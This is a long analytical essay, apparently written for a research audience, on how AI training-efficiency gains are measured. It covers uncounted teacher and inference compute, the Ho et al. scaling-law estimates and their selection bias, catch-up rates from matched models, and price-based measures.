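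Reinforcement learning can be missing from a model's compute figure even when the developer reports post-training. DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning ability from a model in its R1 series, but V3's 5,000 post-training hours don't include the reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason. According to Patel and colleagues, the R1 paper gave no compute figure. They suspect, without offering direct evidence, that DeepSeek wanted to hide how many chips it had. Anyone who adds R1's compute to V3's also has to check which base model the R1-series model started from. If it was V3's own, adding R1's full total would count V3's pretraining twice.

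Headline figures also leave out the computing a model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Suppose a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters gives a direct answer in 500 tokens and a reasoned one in 20,000. The direct answer takes 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP and the reasoned one takes 1.5 × 10¹⁵, or 40 times as much.

Training takes three times as many operations per token as generation, so the total compute used for answering starts to exceed the compute used for training once a model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 44 trillion tokens, or 89 billion direct answers but only 2.2 billion answers with reasoning. OpenAI's accounts show that running models can cost more than the final training runs. Epoch AI gives a figure of $1.8 billion for running OpenAI's models in 2024, almost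 four times its estimate for the final runs, and this probably excludes what Microsoft spent on running them in its own products.

A reasoning model may match an older model's test score with a quarter of the training compute while using 40 times as much compute per answer. Some of the fourfold reduction in training compute then comes from using more compute to answer. A fair comparison either gives both models the same compute budget per answer or reports both budgets.

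### How an omission becomes an efficiency gain

If an old method uses compute C, and a new one uses c in its final training run plus an unreported amount h, the apparent gain is C/c. The full gain is C/(c + h). The difference is extreme for DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that was distilled from BERT, a larger "teacher" model Google had already trained. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

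Training DistilBERT took 3% as much compute as training BERT, but it used BERT's outputs, so BERT had to be trained first. The gain is 33-fold (1/0.03) if only DistilBERT's run is counted and 0.97 if BERT's is included, because the two runs together took 103% of BERT's compute. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher model would therefore use slightly more compute to train both than to train BERT alone.

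A teacher can serve many students, however. If n students share its cost equally, each one's gain is

1 / (0.03 + 1/n)

| Students sharing the teacher | Compute per student (BERT = 100) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 13 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 32 |
| Teacher not counted | 3 | 33 |

Even the factor of 33 is probably too high, because ordinary training might have reached 97% of BERT's performance with less compute than BERT used. If half had been enough, the gain would be a factor of about 17, counting only the student's compute.

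The student also learns by comparing its predictions with the teacher's, so the teacher has to process the training text too. The added share of compute is M / (3 × N), the same as for synthetic text, which comes to 56% for a student 60% of the teacher's size. If the 3% leaves this out, the true share is 4.7% and the gain falls from a factor of 33 to 21.

Final-run figures for larger models also leave out the compute used for other development work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) contrasts DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, and treats this 11-fold difference as evidence of better algorithms. Both figures cover final runs, so the comparison is reasonable for those runs, apart from the help that V3 had from R1. But DeepSeek did not necessarily develop its model with an eleventh of Meta's compute. If other work took three times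 as much compute as the final run at DeepSeek, and only as much as the final run at Meta, the ratio of the totals would be 5.5.

Unreported compute distorts a yearly rate only if its share of the total changes. Suppose that, over four years, the unreported compute behind a typical model grew from equal to the final run's compute to nine times as much. Total compute would then have risen from 2 to 10 times that of the final run, and a measurement based on final runs would overstate the savings by a factor of 5, or about 1.5 per year. Distillation and synthetic data have both become more common, so such measurements probably do overstate the savings, though by an unknown amount.

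### Choosing what to count

The final run alone is the right basis for checking chip-hours against operations, or for comparing two training recipes that start from the same data and use no teacher model. That comparison should exclude the experiments that led to each recipe, because a developer who already knows the recipe does not have to repeat them. Interconnects likewise calls the final-run figure useful for judging learning efficiency but deceptive as the cost of a model.

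The student-only count measures how much compute someone with access to a teacher needs to produce a similar model, which affects how fast capabilities spread. By Anthropic's account, which Denain and Wu cite, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax did not have to supply the compute for Claude's training, so leaving out that compute gives a realistic estimate of what MiniMax needed. But an estimate of how much compute the world needs to reach Claude's level for the first time must count the teacher's compute in full.

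Dividing the teacher's training compute among several models makes sense for a company that trains one large model and distils a family of smaller ones from it. The company should divide by the number of models it has actually made, including the teacher if it sells that too. Dividing by the number of students it hopes to make later could produce almost any gain up to 33 in DistilBERT's case.

The cost of staying at the frontier includes all R&D compute, even failed runs and models that were never released. On the 2024 estimate, a company in OpenAI's position that budgeted only for its final training runs would have had about a tenth of the money it needed.

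## Estimating efficiency gains from a statistical model of past language models

Researchers can measure how fast training is becoming more efficient by taking an old result and finding how much compute later methods need to match it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, halving about every 16 months. For language models, Ho and colleagues instead fitted a formula to hundreds of published results. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, which became the standard figure for software progress.

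### Matching AlexNet with less compute

AlexNet reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the program's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown trained most of the later designs themselves and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. AlexNet took 90 passes through the photographs. EfficientNet, the most efficient design in 2019, took about 4 passes, or about 22 times fewer, and used half as many operations in each, so it needed about 44 times fewer operations in total.

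Small training choices affect the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule often made the later designs look two to four times as efficient without meaningfully changing their final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown think the 44-fold estimate is probably too low overall, because it leaves out any gains AlexNet made over earlier methods.

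The estimated rate can depend on the task and the level of performance chosen. In machine translation, the transformer matched a three-year-old model with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every 6 months. For a higher accuracy on ImageNet, Hernandez and Brown found that it halved every 17 months, nearly the same rate as before. But in a later analysis of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu, described in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), the halving time varied about tenfold with the accuracy chosen.

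Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to about a hundred image models of all levels of accuracy, so they didn't have to choose a target accuracy. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. That rate compounds to a factor of about 640 over seven years, compared with the factor of 44 that Hernandez and Brown measured. The two results cover different models and levels of accuracy, but the gap is a reason to be careful with totals calculated by compounding a fitted rate.

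### A scaling law that changes with time

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and could use 231 for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the size of the training text and the loss on a standard test, either WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, or the Penn Treebank. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper. It excluded distilled models, so uncounted teacher compute is not a problem.

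The formula is the Chinchilla scaling law with one change. Parameters and tokens become more effective each year:

L = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and n and d are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If d is 0.9, the amount of text a model needs for the same effect shrinks by a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5, each year. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss, E, because their data were too noisy to estimate it.

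The fit does not give n and d directly. It estimates the products a = αn and b = βd, which measure how fast each term shrinks per year when the model and its training text stay the same size. Dividing by the exponents converts these into efficiency growth. With the preprint's estimates:

n = a / α = 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.06

d = b / β = 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90

Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to 0.96. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, which gives a halving time of 12 × ln 2 / 0.96, or 8.7 months. The preprint's figure is 8.4 months because it is the median of 100 fits, each to a random resample of the models.

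Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula and compared them by cross-validation. They fitted each variant to all but one of the language models, predicted the loss of the omitted model, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred variant has separate constants A and B for each test set but the same exponents and growth rates for all. It explained about 91% of the variation in the omitted models' losses. This is good evidence that the formula predicts loss well, but its estimates of what caused the improvements could still be wrong.

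### The published intervals

The preprint gives an interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, and the conference version, which Ho and colleagues published later in 2024, gives 2 to 22 months. These intervals are not directly comparable because the first is a 95% interval for the preferred formula alone, while the second is a 90% interval that also covers disagreement between formulas. An appendix to the conference version allows a comparison at the same level.

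| Version | Formulas included | Central halving time | 95% interval | Interval as yearly factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months | 1.8–6.3 |
| Preprint | Ten best variants | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 months | 1.6–256 |
| Conference | Preferred formula | 6.1 months | 2.4–14.8 months | 1.8–32 |
| Conference | All main types of formula | 7.5 months | 0.9–24.6 months | 1.4–10,000 |

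Ho and colleagues say they corrected errors in the data and changed how they combined the formulas to better represent the differences between those formulas. They are sceptical of the very fast rates at one end of the interval. The slow end, a gain of 40% a year, is easier to believe.

The result also depends on how researchers count training text. Ho and colleagues counted distinct tokens. When they instead counted all tokens processed, including repeats, the halving time fell from 6.1 to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass for models with no recorded number of passes, it fell to 1.7 months, and the interval no longer excluded zero progress. They prefer distinct tokens because each repeated pass adds less than the one before, and some of the papers report 100 to 1,000 passes.

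### Checking the 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their rate to calculate that software progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite the same factor for a longer period, 2012 to 2023.

A halving time is enough to check the dates. A total factor of 22,000 requires 14.4 halvings (log₂ 22,000), which take 115 months, or 9.6 years, at 8 months each. Eleven years at that rate would give a factor of about 93,000. Nine years would give only about 12,000, or about 22,000 with the conference version's halving time of 7.5 months. The published rate therefore fits the original dates but not the later ones.

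The total efficiency gain is much less certain than it looks, because shortening the halving time by half a month almost doubles it. Over nine years, the preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time corresponds to a total gain between 210-fold and 3-million-fold. The conference version's interval of 2 to 22 months corresponds to a gain between 30-fold and 2 × 10¹⁶-fold.

No one has observed a gain of this size. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, though they would hardly expect to, because early researchers did not train models with enough compute for the comparison. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a tenfold gain.

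### How much came from scale

Ho and colleagues compare the 22,000-fold gain with growth in physical compute, which they put at about a million-fold. Together, the two increase effective compute 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounts for 58% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, though they describe the share as slightly under two-thirds. The million-fold estimate is also high, because compute that doubles every six months grows only 262,000-fold in nine years.

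"Algorithmic progress in language models" also divides up the improvement in perplexity using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The calculation adds more parameters, more text and better algorithms in every possible order, and averages how much each one improves the prediction. By this measure, scaling up parameters and text accounts for 60–95% of the improvement and better algorithms for 5–40%.

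The range is wide because the shares depend on which models are compared. In the conference version, data efficiency accounts for about 44% of the improvement from a 2012 language model to a 2016 one, but only 5% of the improvement from an early transformer in 2018 to GPT-2 in 2019. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in software progress after 2018, and they think the smaller share is more likely due to developers beginning to increase compute much faster.

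### What the formula takes for granted

In the formula, a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor for small and large models. The experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM contradict this, because the transformer's gain grew with compute. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the transformer's gain rises only from 8.4 at 10²² FLOP to 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

If efficiency gains grow with compute, and compute grows every year, the estimate of progress over time will include gains that developers could get only by training larger models. Ho and colleagues tested formulas that allow for this by letting the exponents change over time, and these predicted nearly as well as their preferred formula. The data therefore cannot show whether software progress shifts the curve of loss against compute or makes it steeper.

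The separate estimate of the gain from the Chinchilla rule varies with scale, and the conference version of the paper lowers it. For a model the size of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, the estimated gain falls from 4 to 1.6.

Time also stands in for invention, so anything that lowered test losses from year to year counts as software progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that one year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Some changes in tokenization or training text have had larger effects:

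- Splitting words into parts lowered the perplexity of one older model by about 30%, the equivalent of 3.4 years of progress.
- Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training set of a 1.3-billion-parameter model lowered its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, the equivalent of 3.7 years. Much of that gain may be specific to a test made of Wikipedia articles.

Ho and colleagues argue that such changes mostly add noise, because they are too small in an average year to explain the trend. About 13% of the models had been trained on the test text, but a fit restricted to models trained only on the matching training text gave an estimate of 5.7 months, close to the main result.

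The formula also gives every laboratory the same software quality on a given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) dropped this assumption. It fitted the test scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with separate terms for compute, release period and developer. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5 over the period.

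Some of the 61-fold difference may come from uncounted compute, since Mertens and colleagues list the use of teacher models as one of a developer's possible advantages. Even so, laboratories clearly differ too much for the date to be a good measure of software quality.

### When better laboratories choose different amounts of compute

Differences between laboratories would add only noise if they were unrelated to how much compute or text each laboratory used. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that they probably are related, because laboratories choose how much to scale up after seeing how well their methods work.

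To illustrate the effect, suppose every doubling of effective text lowers the loss by 0.10, and every laboratory's methods become twice as efficient each year. Laboratory A's methods are twice as good as laboratory B's, so it uses a quarter of the text.

| Year | Laboratory | Tokens | Efficiency | Effective tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 billion | 2 | 2 billion | 2.90 |
| 1 | B | 4 billion | 1 | 4 billion | 2.80 |
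| 2 | A | 2 billion | 4 | 8 billion | 2.70 |
| 2 | B | 8 billion | 2 | 16 billion | 2.60 |

A researcher who sees only the dates, tokens and losses would compare the laboratories within a year. Four times as much text appears to lower the loss by 0.10, so each doubling seems to lower it by 0.05, half the true effect. From year 1 to year 2, each laboratory doubles its text and its loss falls by 0.20. The researcher attributes 0.05 of that fall to the extra text and the other 0.15 to software. Since 0.15 is equivalent to three doublings of text, software seems to improve by a factor of 8 per year, when the true factor is 2.

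The fit matches all four losses exactly, so neither the errors nor cross-validation would reveal the mistake. The same calculation can also underestimate progress. If the laboratory with better methods used four times as much text instead of a quarter, the estimate would be only 1.26 times a year.

Whitfill proves, for a simplified formula with one input and under mild conditions, that the estimate of progress is too low if better methods tend to be used with more text, and too high if they tend to be used with less. Both patterns are plausible. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company whose methods already put it ahead has less reason to scale up.

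Whitfill simulated how large the bias could be, using the dates and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' data. A true growth rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when the correlation between text and quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously.

Controlled experiments that keep the method the same, like those behind Chinchilla, give an exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The rate of progress is b / β, so using the larger exponent divides it by about nine. Because this rate is logarithmic, the halving time rises from 8 months to 6 years, and the total gain falls from 22,000-fold to 3-fold.

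Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is probably the missing irreducible loss. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, 1% more text for a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens lowers the token term by 0.37% but the total loss by only 0.06%. A formula without an irreducible loss has to fit that small change with a small exponent, and its b will be small for the same reason. Dividing that b by an exponent from a formula with an irreducible loss therefore probably exaggerates the bias.

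Ho and colleagues had considered this explanation for their low exponents and given it little weight, because adding an irreducible loss to the formula hardly changed the exponents. But the fitted irreducible loss was close to zero, so the new formula was almost the same as the original. The size of the bias remains unknown.

Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, responded in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho agreed that it is "clearly false" that all laboratories have equally good software, and called Whitfill's argument potentially devastating. Whitfill had also found a bug in the paper's code, but fixing it changed the numbers only slightly.

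Ho still thinks that software progress is several-fold a year, because different approaches give such rates. Ho's best guess, which also covers post-training, has risen to 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Estimates from later models are even higher, up to 60 times a year in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). But the agreement between approaches is weaker support than it seems, because most of them use data on models whose developers chose their own compute and could therefore share the bias Whitfill describes.

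### Why the split between data and parameters is unstable

The preprint's central estimates attribute almost all the progress to data efficiency, which grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, while parameter efficiency grows only 6% a year. These figures are much less reliable than their product. The 95% interval for a, the yearly change in the parameter term, runs from −0.058 to 0.032, and the interval for b, the yearly change in the data term, from −0.002 to 0.080. Both intervals include zero, so the fit does not establish progress in either parameter efficiency or data efficiency separately.

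The two estimates are uncertain because the fit uses only the total loss, and different combinations of a and b can explain it about equally well. Random resamples of the models that lower one estimate tend to raise the other. These errors partly cancel in the combined rate, which is why its interval excludes zero.

When the preprint counts processed tokens instead of distinct ones, its model gives implausible rates of progress for both parameters and text. The estimates for that case are a = −0.069, α = 0.135, b = 0.075 and β = 0.024, which imply that each year parameters became 40% less effective and text became about 23 times more effective. Ho reports in the 2026 essay that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated progress to parameters instead.

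Cleaner training text and better model design can each let a model reach a given loss with fewer tokens. The formula counts both gains in d, so even a reliable value for data efficiency would not show how much of the gain came from better text and how much from better ways of learning from it.

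## Estimating efficiency gains from later models that match earlier ones

A simpler way to measure software progress needs no formula for loss. A researcher picks a level of capability, such as a test score, and lists the models that have reached it in order of release. The researcher keeps only the models that used less training compute than every earlier one on the list, plots the logarithm of their compute against release date, and fits a straight line. If the line falls by one order of magnitude a year, the compute needed for that level is shrinking tenfold a year.

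For just two models, released m months apart and trained with compute C₁ and then C₂, the rate is

yearly factor = (C₁ / C₂)^(12/m)

### Working out a rate from two models

Scher, a researcher at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion parameters on each token, took 7.8 × 10²³, or an eleventh as much. It came out 7.5 months later and scored higher:

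(8.6 × 10²⁴ / 7.8 × 10²³)^(12/7.5) = 46 times a year

Unlike the older model, the newer one reasons at length before answering, which may account for some of its lead. But the two models score about the same before post-training, so most of the elevenfold efficiency gain probably comes from pretraining.

Over a longer period, the rate looks much lower. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released five years later. Both took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU. The efficiency gain is how much more compute older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. Epoch AI estimates this from the scores of other GPT models that do not reason before answering, and finds a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

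GPT-4 provides a rough check. It scored 86% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, and used about 67 times as much compute. If gpt-oss-20b is roughly level with GPT-4, it represents a 67-fold efficiency gain over GPT-3 in 5.2 years, or 2.2 times a year. This is probably too low, because GPT-4 had already benefited from almost three years of software progress, and GPT-3's methods would have needed more than 67 times the compute to match it.

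Short gaps between models make the yearly rate unreliable, because the formula raises any error in the compute ratio to the power 12/m, where m is the gap in months. If the ratio is wrong by a factor of 2, the yearly rate is off by 15% for models five years apart, by a factor of 3 for models 7.5 months apart, and by a factor of 4,096 for models one month apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The formula turns this into an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times, per year, although the gap in compute mostly reflects a difference between the two companies.

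### Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

To use more models, Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages scores on ten tests. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025, and Scher left out those with speculative compute estimates. Scher then set a threshold at every five points of the index and fitted a line to the record-setting models at each threshold. The table shows some of the results.

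| Index score | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023–July 2025 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024–July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024–September 2025 | 17 times |
| 40 | 6 | January–September 2025 | 17 times |
| 45 | 6 | February–September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August–September 2025 | 2.1 times |
| 60 | 2 | August–September 2025 | 5.7 times |

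Scher weighted the thresholds by judgement and averaged their slopes, which gave an efficiency gain of 57 times a year, rounded to "60×" in the post's title. The median slope gives 16 times a year.

Much of the difference comes from the score of 45. Without that threshold, the weighted average falls to about 25 times a year, while the median stays at 16. Grok 3, the first model in these data to reach 45, took an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same score about a week later with far less, and Scher acknowledges that software did not improve tenfold in that week. A reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result, but withdrew the claim after Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44 and 16 times a year. The median is the more robust of Scher's two figures.

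The method is also biased because it always selects the lowest compute estimate, and taking the median does not remove this bias. Suppose one model reaches a score, and ten more reach it over the next year with the same true compute. If each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth, which is Epoch AI's standard for "confident", the lowest of the ten will typically be about 2.8 times too low. Software then appears to have improved 2.8-fold in a year when it has not improved at all. With estimates graded "likely", which allows a factor of 10, the false gain is about 8.6-fold. Both figures assume independent errors. Scher ran into this problem when an early version of the analysis gave a gain of about 200 times a year because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong.

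Gaps in the data can also make the lines steeper. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier, plausibly with less compute, but there is no good estimate of how much it used. Leaving it out makes the line for that level start too high.

Taking other research into account, Scher settled on an efficiency gain of 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. The sceptical reader predicted 3 × 10²³, or about a thirteenth, so the two disagreed less about the measurement than about what it means. Testing these predictions now requires the 2025 version of the index, because a score of 65 on a different set of tests would represent a different level of capability.

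### Putting many tests on one scale

A single test covers only a narrow range of ability. Early models score close to zero on hard tests, and recent ones get nearly everything right on easy tests. Ho and colleagues therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale, using 1,324 scores. They fitted this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models link their tests.

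To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The fit uses neither compute nor release date, so the scale does not assume the trends that the researchers want to measure.

To get from capability to efficiency, they assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

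C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same methods and data and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the best-performing models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly efficiency gain of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9, or about 6 times

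The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of about 4-fold a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs, and they trust its estimate less.

They also tried other methods:

| Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
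|---|---|---|
| k from Llama models, progress among the most capable models | 6 times | 1–50 |
| k from Llama models, progress among the most efficient models | 9 times | 3–40 |
| k from all models, progress among the most capable models | 2.7 times | 1.1–6.5 |
| k from all models, progress among the most efficient models | 3.5 times | 2.6–4.8 |
| Later models matched directly to earlier ones | 10 times | 2–400 |
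| One regression on compute and release date | 20 times | 7–40 |

The narrow ranges in the third and fourth rows are misleading. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the benefit of software to compute. That makes k too high and the efficiency gain too low. The regression in the last row is meant to separate the two effects, but compute and software rise together so closely that this is barely possible with the data.

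Direct matching, the method Scher used, gives the widest range of estimates. For capability levels between 1.3 and 1.6, the compute needed fell by a factor of 300 a year. For levels between 1.4 and 1.7, which mostly overlap with the first set, it fell by a factor of 10 a year. Ho and colleagues put this method in an appendix and fairly call it quite unreliable. Scher replies, also fairly, that their main method relies on even fewer models for its crucial step.

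Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis because the compute for a student model's final training run doesn't include the teacher's compute. They could not reliably identify every distilled model, since developers seldom disclose distillation. Even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. When they included the known distilled models, the estimated efficiency gain was about 5 times a year, close to the original 6. Either distillation matters less than expected or it was already common among the models in the main analysis.

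### What a matching score can hide

Scher used each model's best score, which favours recent reasoning models because they use more computation to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scores about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with extended reasoning and 41 without it, a gap of nearly two of Scher's thresholds. Scher considers this a minor problem for judging dangerous uses, where the cost of answering is often small. It matters more for everyday commercial work, where that cost recurs with every task.

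Most of the compute figures also leave out post-training. Scher believes that post-training adds less than 10% to the compute for the vast majority of these models, which would barely change the slopes. It adds much more for some reasoning models, such as Grok 4.

Developers may also train for the tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing tests on which leading developers had published results with tests on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the tests with published results. That is small compared with the 0.55 units the best models gain each year, but with a k of 0.168 it is equivalent to doubling the training compute. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that developers target tests. A twofold error would still matter when comparing models released a few months apart.

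### Catching up and moving ahead

The methods so far mostly measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability that comes from better software. Measuring it directly would require knowing what older methods could have achieved with today's compute, but nobody trains models with older methods at full size.

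Catching up to existing models is probably faster than surpassing them, because later developers know that the goal is achievable, may know how others achieved it, and can train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation). Distillation helps a small model approach its teacher but does much less to produce a model better than any teacher. Scher objects to excluding distilled models from a measure of catch-up because developers who are behind will use whatever models are available.

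Forecasting how quickly a capability will spread requires the catch-up rate. At 20 times a year, a developer with a hundredth of today's leading compute would reach today's best level in about 18 months. At the limits of Scher's interval, this would take 6.6 years or 10 months. A government that regulates models above a fixed amount of compute needs this rate to estimate when smaller models will be as capable as the ones it regulates.

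Forecasting how good the best models will become requires the frontier rate. Using their main method, Ho and colleagues estimate that better software adds about 0.30 of the 0.55 units that the best models gain each year. With k at 0.168, the remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5 times a year, in line with the growth measured directly. On these figures, progress would slow by almost half if compute stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate.

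Forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own development without more chips or people, also need a measure of how fast AI's efficiency grows, meaning the work it gets from each unit of compute on tasks it can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks. In this model, an explosion requires that efficiency grow faster than research effort and that AI take over more of the tasks quickly enough. The paper estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and research staff by a factor of 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

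Using Scher's rate of 20-fold a year instead would raise the ratio to 3.5 and make an explosion look much more likely. But Scher measured the compute needed to train a model, while Tadepalli's condition concerns the compute needed to run one. Even with the right measure, the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli finds that the efficiency rate alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than the other five inputs combined.

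### Falling prices as a measure of efficiency

The price of running a model is public even when its training compute is secret, so researchers can track the lowest price of running a model that reaches a given score in the same way. Epoch AI did this for six tests and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. The fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not continue.

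Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold per year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33%. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, cost $0.12 in December 2024 and scored 53%. That is a 313-fold drop in price over 21 months, or 27-fold per year. Epoch AI's estimate is higher because it comes from a line fitted to six models.

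Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs. In Scher's comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, while Qwen2.5-72B generated 8.5 million. Scher estimates that the tests cost $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. But at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the newer model used only about a third as much compute, so price can be a poor guide to compute, at least for a single pair of models.

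Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the per-token problem by calculating the cost of running an entire test from the number of tokens used and the lowest available price. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. To try to isolate the contribution of better software, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can host these models, so competition should keep prices near the cost of the hardware, and price drops are less likely to come from shrinking profit margins. They also divided the yearly factor by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, because the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls about 30% a year.

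| | GPQA Diamond | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 times a year | 11.7 times a year |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% interval for the adjusted figure | 1.5–6.8 | 1.4–7.9 |

The close agreement in the third row is reassuring, but the result depends on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of only those with the best value, the adjusted figure fell to 1.9 for AIME and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond figure would mean that software got slightly worse. They argue that many developers have aims other than low cost on these tests, such as speed. The rate also varies with performance. For all models on GPQA Diamond, before any adjustment, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest range of scores and only 1.7 in the lowest.

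Other price studies find faster falls. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* also counts the full cost of a task, and its rate is equivalent to a 64-fold fall per year. Its data start with GPT-4 in June 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in those early years.

Even a perfect measure of price would not measure training efficiency. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one on far more text, as with K2-Horizon's 3.7B model. The price of reaching a given score then falls, even though training the model took more compute. Also, while the cost of matching a given score fell, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

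### Ho's best guess of ten times a year

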